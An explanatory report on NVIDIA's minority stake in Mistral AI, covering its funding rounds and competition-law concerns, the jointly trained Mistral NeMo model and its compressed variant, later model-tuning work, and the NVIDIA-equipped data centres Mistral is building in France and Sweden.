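# NVIDIA's investment in Mistral AI and their technical partnership

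## The two companies and NVIDIA's part in Mistral's funding rounds

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sells products based on them to businesses and public bodies. NVIDIA is an American company whose chips most AI developers, including Mistral, use to train and run their models. NVIDIA owns a small stake in Mistral, supplies it with hardware and has built models with it. It has invested in at least three of Mistral's five funding rounds since 2023. Neither company has published how much NVIDIA paid or how large its stake is.

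### The companies and some terms

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's AI laboratory in Paris (Chowdhry, 2023, *Mistral AI*). By September 2026 the company had more than 125 customers, and its finance chief expected $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Mistral is large by European standards but small beside its American rivals. Investors valued Anthropic at nearly 40 times as much as Mistral.

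NVIDIA, founded in 1993, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. GPUs were originally made for drawing images, but they can carry out many simple calculations at once, which is also what training and running a neural network requires. NVIDIA reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026, up 73% from a year earlier. At that rate, it takes in the annual revenue Mistral hopes for in less than a day and a half.

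A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run and modify the model on their own machines. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, though the licence may still restrict how they are used. Strictly, "open source" means more than open weights. In *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024), France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, described a range from open-weights models, the most common sort, to fully open ones, whose developers also publish the code, the architecture, the training data and the learning process. It added that published weights help companies adapt or run a model, but do little or nothing to help them train their own from scratch. Mistral has released many models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify,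 resell and host them, including for profit. It has kept others proprietary, among them the first Mistral Large of February 2024.

Young companies like Mistral fund their growth by selling new shares in rounds, usually starting with a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Each round sets a post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company including the new money. An investor's stake is the amount invested divided by that valuation, so €100 million at a post-money valuation of €2 billion buys 5%.

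### The five rounds

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists the amounts of all five rounds, which total €5.79 billion.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Post-money valuation | NVIDIA's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | About €240 million | None known |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz | €2 billion | Absent from investor lists, but see below |
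| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst | €5.8 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | €11.7 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics | Above €21 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed |

The seed valuation comes from a June 2023 TechCrunch report. The Series A valuation comes from Latham & Watkins, the lead investor's lawyers, in *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). Coverager's *Mistral AI raises €600 million* splits Series B into €468 million of equity and €132 million of debt.

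Venture-capital firms led the first three rounds, and industrial companies led or co-led the last two. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips, led Series C. Samsung led Series D with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages. Mistral intends to spend part of the new money on computing capacity, according to its press release in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). Its data centres run on NVIDIA chips, so some of the investors' money will become NVIDIA's revenue.

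### When NVIDIA first put money in

Published counts of NVIDIA's investments in Mistral differ, and some are wrong. The investor profile in Tech.eu's *Nvidia* (2026) lists two Mistral rounds with a combined size of €4.7 billion. That is exactly the size of Series C plus Series D, so the profile omits Series B, although Coverager's investor list and the one in *Year-old LLM vendor Mistral AI raises £510m Series B* both name NVIDIA in that round. NVIDIA therefore certainly invested in three rounds, but it is unclear whether it also invested in December 2023.

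That month Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Mistral Nears $2 Billion Valuation With Andreessen Horowitz Backing* (2023) reported that a deal of roughly €450 million was in its final stages. More than €325 million of it was equity. NVIDIA and Salesforce, a business-software company, had agreed to add €120 million in convertible debt, a loan that can later turn into shares, typically when the company next sells stock. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and warned that details might change. NVIDIA declined to comment.

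The total did change, to the €385 million that Mistral announced. Chowdhry's list of Series A investors includes Salesforce and omits NVIDIA. Baker McKenzie (2023) announced that it had advised Salesforce on its part in the round, and there is no known similar notice for NVIDIA. On their own, these sources would suggest that NVIDIA dropped out.

Two later documents suggest otherwise. Orru (2024) wrote in *French Startup Mistral AI Raises $650 Million in Bid to Scale Up* that by December 2023 Mistral had raised just over $500 million and had also committed to sell small stakes to NVIDIA, Microsoft and Salesforce. The seed round and Series A together come to €490 million, or about $530 million, so at least some of these commitments seem to have been in addition to the announced rounds. In May 2024, the month before Series B, the Autorité de la concurrence drew up a diagram of technology companies'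 investments that already showed Mistral among NVIDIA's holdings. The regulator used public research as well as industry sources, so its diagram may be partly based on the same press reports.

Most likely, NVIDIA committed money in December 2023, as convertible debt outside the headline amount, and first appeared as a named investor in June 2024. Microsoft's €15 million investment in early 2024 took the same form, a bond convertible into shares. The date of NVIDIA's payment is not public.

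Mistral's shareholder is almost certainly NVIDIA itself, though some sources credit the stake to its venture-capital arm, NVentures. The deal tracker InforCapital does so for Series B, and The Hindu's *French AI startup Mistral raises $640 million at $6 billion valuation* says the "investment arms" of IBM, Samsung, Cisco and NVIDIA joined that round. Fuller investor lists contradict both. Coverager's list includes Samsung Venture Investment Corporation and Salesforce Ventures but simply "Nvidia", and the Series D list in Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* includes Salesforce Ventures and NVIDIA itself. Since both lists identify other companies' venture arms, they would presumably have named NVentures if it were the investor.

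### How large the stake could be

Series C is the one round whose published figures put a ceiling on NVIDIA's cheque. ASML (2025) invested €1.3 billion and received about 11% of Mistral on a fully diluted basis, meaning that the count includes shares which options and similar rights could still create. Orrick (2025) names seven other investors: DST Global, Andreessen Horowitz, Bpifrance, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Lightspeed and NVIDIA. They shared the rest:

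€1.7 billion − €1.3 billion = €0.4 billion

€0.4 billion ÷ €11.7 billion ≈ 3.4%

NVIDIA's new money in September 2025 bought at most about 3.4% of Mistral, and that much only if the other six investors put in almost nothing. If all seven had invested equally, each would have put in about €57 million for half a per cent. These estimates use rounded figures, and if the rounding all went one way, the maximum would be a little above 4%.

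This does not determine NVIDIA's total holding, because it leaves out whatever NVIDIA bought before and after. The early investments matter most. Suppose NVIDIA supplied half of the €120 million in convertible debt, and the debt converted into shares at the Series A valuation of €2 billion. Its €60 million would then have bought 3% of Mistral, almost as large a stake as the entire €0.4 billion bought in 2025. Both the split and the conversion price are guesses, but they show how little can be inferred about the total holding from the 2025 investment alone.

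However, each round dilutes existing holdings by creating new shares. Series D added €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, which shrank earlier holdings by roughly a seventh, so a 3.4% stake would have become 2.9%. NVIDIA bought more shares in that round for an unknown sum. Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025) called ASML Mistral's main shareholder at around 11%, which implies a looser upper limit on NVIDIA's stake after Series C.

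### What a small stake can and cannot give

A shareholder with a few per cent of a company has little voting power, and any other influence depends on its contract. As a rough guide, ASML's €1.3 billion investment gave it an advisory seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took up. NVIDIA has not announced a seat on either the board or the committee.

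Mensch said at the time of the Series B that Mistral remained fully under its founders' control, as Orru reported. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), which announced the Series C, again stressed the company's independence. These statements come from Mistral and its backers, but no public information about voting power contradicts them.

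Under French merger law, regulators assess whether an investor has "decisive influence" over a company's strategy, and votes are only one factor. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, a minority shareholder can acquire such influence through rights that go beyond the usual protection of its money, such as vetoes or the power to appoint executives. Privileged commercial ties, such as an exclusive contract, also count. In exceptional cases an investor needs no shares at all. In 1991 the regulator's predecessor concluded that the razor maker Gillette had decisive influence over the owner of the rival Wilkinson brand, although Gillette held only non-voting convertible bonds and agreements that let it influence Wilkinson's commercial policy. NVIDIA also seems to have started with convertible debt and has commercial ties to Mistral, but there is no public evidence that its terms resembled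 Gillette's.

Even a stake that doesn't give an investor control can give it information about the company. The regulator's examples include business plans, current prices and technical details of how a developer builds its models. It saw more risk where one investor backs several competitors, and its list of NVIDIA's holdings in 2024 included Inflection, Deci, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs as well as Mistral. It is unknown whether NVIDIA receives anything sensitive from Mistral as a shareholder, but it would learn a good deal anyway as a supplier and a partner in building models.

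Start-ups also gain from such deals. The regulator called them essential to the sector's development, since few others can afford to finance it, and did not regard them as a problem in themselves. One company it consulted agreed that they ease access to scarce resources in the short term, but warned that they could make a start-up dependent on its partner's chips or infrastructure. In Mistral's case, the shareholding probably contributes less to that dependence than the need for NVIDIA's chips, since a European developer in which NVIDIA held no shares would still struggle to train large models on anything else.

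### What competition authorities have said

In a June 2024 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence found that NVIDIA "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train large models. Companies it consulted were also concerned about NVIDIA's shareholdings in cloud providers, above all CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out computing power. France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, complained that a preferred partnership with NVIDIA allowed such specialised providers to offer GPU access at rates that could be 80% more cost-effective than those of general-purpose clouds. The opinion mentions NVIDIA's stake in Mistral only as one entry in a list of investments. Representatives of Mistral, Google, Microsoft and Orange spoke to the regulator during the inquiry, but the opinion does not list NVIDIA among the companies heard.

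The regulator's main complaint about minority stakes in general was secrecy, because authorities cannot easily judge whether an agreement harms competition without knowing its terms. The regulator proposed using a disclosure rule in the EU's Digital Markets Act, but that rule binds only companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and NVIDIA was not one of them.

The concern about one investor backing many competitors is better supported now than it was in 2024, because NVIDIA's portfolio has grown a great deal. NVIDIA put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in its fiscal year 2026, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of its annual report. Of the 37 European rounds in Tech.eu's profile, 22 date from 2026. In October of that year, NVIDIA took stakes in the medical-booking company Doctolib and three French AI firms as part of a $10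 billion European strategy, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA*.

The French regulator is also investigating NVIDIA directly for suspected anticompetitive conduct. Its officers raided premises in the graphics-card sector in September 2023, and its president, Benoît Cœuré, later confirmed an investigation that could end in a fine, according to heise's *AI*. The inquiry was almost complete by July 2026, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). No ruling is known to have followed, and there is no public sign that the investigation covers NVIDIA's stake in Mistral.

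When the French opinion appeared, the partnerships that authorities elsewhere were examining involved Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Chinese regulators have made preliminary antitrust findings against NVIDIA, but these concern the chips it sells in China under American export controls. NVIDIA does not appear to have replied publicly to the French regulator's remarks about its shareholdings.

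## Mistral NeMo and the later joint work on models

NVIDIA has trained a model jointly with Mistral, tuned finished Mistral models to run faster on its chips, and supplied the chips on which Mistral trains. These contributions involve very different amounts of shared work, though all three tend to be called partnership in press releases. The companies have so far released one jointly trained model, Mistral NeMo, in July 2024, and another has been in development since March 2026.

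### How the companies built Mistral NeMo

Mistral and NVIDIA released Mistral NeMo on 18 July 2024, a month after the funding round in which NVIDIA first appeared as a named investor. The model has 12 billion parameters, or weights, and shares its name with NeMo, NVIDIA's software platform for building models. It comes in a base version, which has had only general training, and an instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. Both have open weights under the Apache 2.0 license.

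NVIDIA said the project combined Mistral's expertise in training data, especially multilingual text, code and conversations, with its own hardware and software. The training run used 3,072 H100 GPUs on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's rented computing service. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter (for the weight, a more precise copy of it, the latest correction and two running averages), or about 195 GB for NeMo, but each H100 has only 80 GB. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training library, therefore splits the model across several GPUs.

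Neither company appears to have published how much text the model was trained on, how long training took or who paid for it. If NVIDIA provided the computing for free, it was in effect investing further in Mistral, but if Mistral paid, it was also NVIDIA's customer.

### Context, tokenizer and test scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. NeMo can take in up to 128,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. It also has a new tokenizer, Tekken, which splits text into tokens. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral NeMo* (2024), Tekken is about 30% more efficient than Mistral's earlier tokenizer at compressing source code and six major languages, twice as efficient for Korean, and three times as efficient for Arabic. An Arabic document would therefore take up about a third as much of the context window as before and cost correspondingly less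 to process.

The two companies compared the base model with Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, both of which had windows of only 8,000 tokens. NVIDIA's *Power Text-Generation Applications with Mistral NeMo 12B Running on a Single GPU* gives the full results, in per cent:

| Test | What it covers | Mistral NeMo 12B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 83.5 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
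| Winograd | Common sense | 76.8 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | Common sense | 70.4 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 60.6 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| NaturalQ | Factual questions | 31.2 | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 73.8 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 50.3 | 46.6 | 43.0 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 68.0 | 71.5 | 62.3 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 61.8 | 56.0 | 57.2 |

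NeMo scored highest on eight of the nine tests and was behind Gemma only on MMLU. However, its developers chose the tests and the models for comparison, and NeMo is about a third larger than Gemma and 50% larger than Llama. The scores also depend heavily on how the tester presents the questions. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) reports only 42.6% for NeMo on MBPP, because its test included no worked examples, while the table's figure comes from a test with three. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released five days after NeMo, scored 42.3% on MBPP without worked examples, but NeMo scored clearly higher than it on MMLU and school mathematics.

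### Training for eight-bit use

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. In NeMo's original 16-bit format, the available numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. In the usual FP8 format for weights, they are 1/8 apart, so a weight of 1.07 rounds to 1.125. One such error is harmless, but billions of them can build up from layer to layer.

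Training with quantisation awareness prepares a model for this. In its standard form, the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Round a copy of the weights to values that FP8 can represent.
2. Run some training text through the rounded copy and measure how wrong its predictions are.
3. Work out how each weight should change to reduce the error, ignoring the rounding in this calculation (a rounded number moves in jumps, so it gives no useful direction).
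4. Apply the changes to the precise weights.

Weights that work only at their exact values produce large errors in the second step, so training moves away from them. Permanently rounding the final model's weights should then reduce its performance only slightly.

Mistral wrote that NeMo's training allowed FP8 use "without any performance loss", but it did not describe its method or publish FP8 scores beside 16-bit ones. NVIDIA's technical post describes post-training quantisation, which means rounding a model's values after training. The two accounts are compatible, since a model trained with quantisation awareness still needs converting at the end, but they do not show how much the quantisation-aware training helped. Mistral's claim is plausible because large models usually lose little performance at 8 bits even without such training.

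### Fitting the model on one GPU

NeMo has 12.2 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 24.4 GB, close to the 24.5 GB file in NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct*. Storing them in FP8 halves that to 12.2 GB.

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every token, each layer stores a set of numbers called keys and values, so that the model need not recompute them whenever it adds a word. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407* lists 40 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits, the size of this cache is:

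2 (key and value) × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 163,840 bytes per token

163,840 bytes × 128,000 tokens ≈ 21 GB

The cache would be four times as large if NeMo's 32 attention heads did not share keys and values in groups of four. Even so, a full context takes almost as much memory as the 16-bit weights:

| Weights | Cache | Memory for weights | Memory for a full context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
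| 16-bit | 16-bit | 24.4 GB | 21.0 GB | 45.4 GB |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 12.2 GB | 21.0 GB | 33.2 GB |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 12.2 GB | 10.5 GB | 22.7 GB |

NVIDIA advertised NeMo as fitting on a single L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB, or a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. The L40S can just hold the weights and the cache for the full context at 16 bits. The 16-bit weights alone would fill the RTX 4090. FP8 weights leave about 12 GB on that card, enough for a 16-bit cache of some 70,000 tokens, and fewer in practice because the software also needs memory. Using the full context on the RTX 4090 therefore requires quantising the cache as well, which leaves almost no spare memory. Serving several people at once takes more memory, since each conversation has its own cache.

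Although Mistral trained NeMo with NVIDIA, the model also runs on other companies' hardware. FuriosaAI's *Mistral NeMo* describes an FP8 version with a 16-bit cache running on two of the South Korean company's accelerator cards.

### NVIDIA's smaller version

Six days after the release, NVIDIA began training a smaller version of NeMo with about 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base* lists NVIDIA as the developer and says the model was trained between 24 July and 10 August 2024. Sreenivas and colleagues describe three stages of the work.

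The researchers first retuned the original model, the "teacher", on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own data. They then pruned the model, removing its least useful parts. To find these parts, they ran 1,024 text samples through the model and ranked its parts by how strongly they responded. They cut the vector that carries each token through the model from 5,120 numbers to 4,096, and the inner width of each layer's processing block from 14,336 to 11,520. They kept all 40 layers and all the attention heads. The pruned model had 8.4 billion parameters.

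Pruning damages a model, so the last stage was distillation, in which the smaller "student" learns to imitate the teacher. Both models read the same text, and at each point both assign a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ T(w) × log(T(w) / S(w))

Here T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, S(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree exactly. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the correct next word alone, because they also include which other words were likely according to the teacher. This stage used 380 billion tokens.

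The 8-billion-parameter base model beat Llama 3.1 8B on all nine tests in the paper. Against the original NeMo it was ahead on four and behind on five. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Minitron 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.5 | 56.4 | 48.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| HellaSwag | 83.0 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
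| TruthfulQA | 47.6 | 49.8 | 45.0 |

It is odd for a cut-down copy to program better than the original, but the researchers thought their training data had probably helped, so the results don't reflect compression alone. The copy's lead over Llama also narrowed in places, and after both models were instruction-tuned, Llama was slightly ahead on the two programming tests.

NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B Model Delivers Unparalleled Accuracy* claims a more than 40-fold saving in computing compared with training from scratch. The paper's own figure of up to 40 times compares 380 billion tokens with the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1. It leaves out the 100 billion tokens used on the teacher and, more importantly, all the computing used to train NeMo, the larger model that had to exist before it could be compressed.

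Keeping all the layers was probably wise. When the same team halved the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the version that lost half its layers scored 16.8% on GSM8K, while the version that lost width instead scored 41.2%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) later fine-tuned the version with fewer layers and found that it retained only about half of the original's accuracy on GSM8K.

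### How joint was the training?

NVIDIA's researchers had to retune the teacher model because they did not have NeMo's training data. Sreenivas and colleagues wrote that NeMo and Llama 3.1 were trained on "different proprietary datasets, which we do not have access to". They started from the base models publicly available on Hugging Face. A teacher is less effective on text unlike its own training data, and retuning it cut the student model's validation loss (its error on held-out text) by more than 6%.

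This is surprising because both companies describe the model as jointly trained, Mistral on its model card and NVIDIA in *mistral-nemo-12b-instruct*. These researchers had no better access to the data behind NVIDIA's joint model than to the data behind Meta's. NVIDIA's technical post also calls the data "Mistral's proprietary dataset", and Mistral's model card names contributors only under the heading "The Mistral AI Team".

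The most likely explanation is that Mistral chose and kept the data, while NVIDIA provided the machines, the training software and engineers who made the run efficient. One research group lacked access to the data, but others at NVIDIA may have seen it. The data must at least have passed through DGX Cloud, and the staff who worked on the run may have had access on terms that barred them from sharing it. NVIDIA did more than a chip supplier normally does, but "trained jointly" overstates its role.

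### Tuning Mistral 3 for NVIDIA chips

NVIDIA had a narrower role in the Mistral 3 family, released on 2 December 2025. Mistral trained the models on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and NVIDIA worked on inference, the running of finished models. The family consists of Mistral Large 3 and nine small models with 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters.

Mistral Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters. It uses 41 billion of them for each token, but all of them must be in memory, which would take 1,350 GB at 16 bits per parameter. An operator therefore has to spread the model over many GPUs that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA adapted its software to do this on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation. One program distributes the experts across the rack and balances the load, while another lets some GPUs process the prompt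 and others generate the answer.

Developers can also use a version in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so the format divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scaling factor, stored in FP8. This brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Only the experts' weights are converted, and the rest keep their original precision. If the format covered the entire model, the weights would take up about 380 GB. NVIDIA described the conversion, which used the open-source tool llm-compressor, but did not say who carried it out.

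NVIDIA announced that Mistral Large 3 had achieved a tenfold performance gain on the GB200 compared with the older H200. In its technical post, NVIDIA more cautiously described the gain as "up to" tenfold and reported that the GB200 produced more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt while each user received 40 tokens per second. That is enough to serve 125,000 people at once, at 8 watts each. The comparison is by electricity used, not by chip or by price, and at only one speed. Some of the gain probably comes from lower precision, because the GB200's Blackwell chips can calculate directly in NVFP4 and the H200's Hopper chips cannot, and some from faster links within the rack. The figure is mainly a reason to buy a GB200, and it doesn't show how much NVIDIA's work on this model achieved.

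Some of the tuning went into vLLM and SGLang, which are open-source programs for running models and do not belong to NVIDIA. For the small models, NVIDIA worked with the makers of llama.cpp and Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers.

A project announced in October 2026 also starts from finished models. *Mistral Advances AI for Engineering with NVIDIA* describes Mistral AI's plan to combine Mistral Large 4, which it trained on NVIDIA chips in its own data centres, with NVIDIA's simulation software. The companies aim to speed up engineering design in industries such as aerospace and car-making. They also intend to publish benchmarks and open datasets for testing AI models of physical processes. They have not yet reported results.

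### The Nemotron Coalition's base model

The companies returned to joint training in 2026. On 16 March, NVIDIA launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies formed to build open models together (NVIDIA, 2026). Its first members were Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral has the largest role in the first project, a base model that it and NVIDIA are developing together and training on DGX Cloud. The other members are to supply data, tests and specialist knowledge, mainly for the tuning that follows.

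The arrangement resembles the one for Mistral NeMo, which carried Mistral's name and replaced an older Mistral model. The new base model, however, is meant to be the basis for Nemotron 4, NVIDIA's next family of open models, so Mistral is helping to build a product line that may compete with its own. In return, Mistral gets influence over the design and presumably a large training run that it does not have to host. Mensch said that Mistral and NVIDIA would "take a leading role in training and advancing frontier models at scale". The companies have not announced the model's size, how they are sharing the costs, or whether NVIDIA can see Mistral's training data this time.

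On 21 October 2026, Mistral still described the base model as a work in progress. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. NVIDIA presented its new open models as a way to advance American technology leadership, an awkward message for a French partner that sells independence from American technology.

NVIDIA credited the coalition with contributing data and expertise to Nemotron 4. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) listed Mistral first among the partners that had developed the family with NVIDIA, ahead of Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike. This credit does not establish that Nemotron 4 Super grew out of the base model planned in March, and no separate release of that base model is known.

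## NVIDIA chips in Mistral's European data centres

Mistral trained NeMo on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud in 2024, but has since begun building its own computing capacity in Europe. It uses some of this capacity for its own models and rents out the rest as Mistral Compute. Every GPU it lists for the service comes from NVIDIA.

Companies usually give the size of an AI data centre in megawatts (MW) of electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Mistral has about 44 MW. It aims to reach 200 MW by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, by 2030.

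### What Mistral announced and what it has built

Mistral launched its computing business on 11 June 2025 at an NVIDIA conference in Paris. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) describes services ranging from bare servers to a fully managed platform and names ten launch partners, including BNP Paribas, Orange and Thales. According to NVIDIA, the first phase was to have 18,000 Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with more sites to follow in 2026.

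According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the first GB200 racks arrived in July 2025 and the newer GB300s in December. The GB200s were handling production work by February 2026, and the first outside customers joined in March.

| Site | Owner or builder | Power | NVIDIA chips | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | Eclairion built the site, Mistral buys the chips | 44 MW | GB200 and GB300 | $830 million loan | Running since early 2026, completion unconfirmed |
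| Les Ulis, near Paris | Mistral runs it, owner of the building undisclosed | 10 MW | GB300 | Undisclosed | Due in the third quarter of 2026, opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge, Sweden | EcoDataCenter, with Mistral | 23 MW at first | Vera Rubin | €1.2 billion | Planned for 2027 |
| Campus IA, Fouju, near Paris | Joint venture of MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and NVIDIA | Up to 1,400 MW, 96 MW of it reserved by Mistral | NVIDIA, types unannounced | First reported as €8.5 billion, later €50 billion | Early construction, Mistral's part due in early 2028 |

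Mistral revealed the Bruyères site in February 2025 together with Eclairion, a French specialist in densely packed data centres. Fluidstack, a British company that has since become American, was to help install the equipment. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* (Laurent, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack had changed its French plans to concentrate on the United States. Fluidstack reportedly left a different project, a $10 billion data centre at Bosquel in northern France. It is unclear whether it also left Bruyères, but Mistral did not mention any industrial partners when it announced its loan for the site.

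Seven banks made that loan in March 2026: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. They lent $830 million (€722 million) for 13,800 GB300 GPUs, including installation, operation and maintenance, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. The loan was limited-recourse, meaning the lenders rely mainly on the project's income and assets for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the rest of the company. Linklaters called it the first such financing of GPUs in Europe.

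The banks expected the new equipment to start operating in the second quarter of 2026. In May, Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, described Bruyères as an existing 40 MW facility that had been training models since early that year, according to VentureBeat (2026). In June, NVIDIA still described the 44 MW data centre as under construction, so the last part may have opened late. Neither company seems to have announced that the data centre is finished.

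It is also unclear how many GPUs are running. NVIDIA wrote in June that Mistral's first deployment was operational with "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems", which does not match a loan for 13,800 GB300s. The 18,000 is probably the planned total, made up of the 13,800 GB300s and about 4,200 older GB200s, which would fit the mix of two generations announced in 2025. A rack of 72 such GPUs draws roughly 120 to 140 kilowatts, so 18,000 would need 30 to 35 MW, leaving some of the 44 MW Mistral had for storage and other equipment. If the two figures described separate GPUs, the combined 31,800 would need at least 53 MW. If 18,000 is the planned total, NVIDIA's statement named the wrong chip and may have counted machines that were not yet running.

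### The smaller sites and the campus at Fouju

The Les Ulis site is for inference. Its equipment includes GB300 racks, Dell hardware and data software from the American company Vast Data, according to StorageNewsletter. heise online's *European AI Autonomy* reports that the Swedish site is due to open in 2027 with an initial 23 MW. It will use Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell.

Campus IA, also called Campus AI, is a much larger project, and NVIDIA is a partner in it as well as a likely supplier. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) announced the project in May 2025. MGX is an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, and Bpifrance is France's public investment bank. The partners do not appear to have published their stakes in the venture.

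Early reports put the investment at €8.5 billion, with a first phase in 2028, according to Akin Gump's *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe's Largest AI Data* (2025). A year later, Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* put it at €50 billion. The lower figure may cover only the first phase. Some of the 650 people in the village of Fouju are worried about the project, and the regional environmental authority called its scale "extraordinary".

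The French grid operator RTE has agreed to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, with room to grow to 1,400 MW (RTE, 2026). In June 2026 the venture gave the builder Eiffage a contract for a substation and shared infrastructure (Eiffage, *Campus AI enters the implementation phase*, 2026). The contract is worth more than €120 million, or about a quarter of one per cent of the €50 billion. On the same day, Gulf Today (2026) reported plans for a second site and up to 3 GW across France.

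Mistral will be a tenant on the campus it partly owns. It has reserved 96 MW there from early 2028, expandable to 200 MW, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Mistral's target is 200 MW by the end of 2027. Linklaters described the goal as to "secure" that capacity, so a signed reservation might count. If the target means running machines, the campus will come too late. Bruyères, Les Ulis and the first stage in Sweden total only 77 MW, so Mistral would need another 123 MW from a larger Swedish site or from places it has not yet named.

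### The training of Mistral Large 4

Mistral released Mistral Large 4, the first large result of this construction, as a public preview in October 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in European data centres that the company operates.

By NVIDIA's specifications, those GPUs have about three times the raw computing power of the 3,072 H100s used for NeMo. The bigger change is that Mistral trained Large 4 itself, on chips NVIDIA supplied, whereas NVIDIA hosted NeMo's training. The run needed about a fifth of the 18,000 GPUs planned for the first phase, or roughly 7 MW. Mistral can therefore train a trillion-parameter model on a small part of the capacity it is building, and it plans to sell much of the rest.

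### Who will use the capacity and pay for it

Reaching 1 GW will cost far more than the €5.79 billion Mistral has raised in five funding rounds. VentureBeat put the planned investment in France and Sweden at €4 billion. If that pays for the first 200 MW, a gigawatt would cost €20 billion at the same rate, or about €36 billion at the Fouju campus's cost per gigawatt. Mistral will have to borrow most of the difference or get partners to pay, and lenders want to see customers before they lend.

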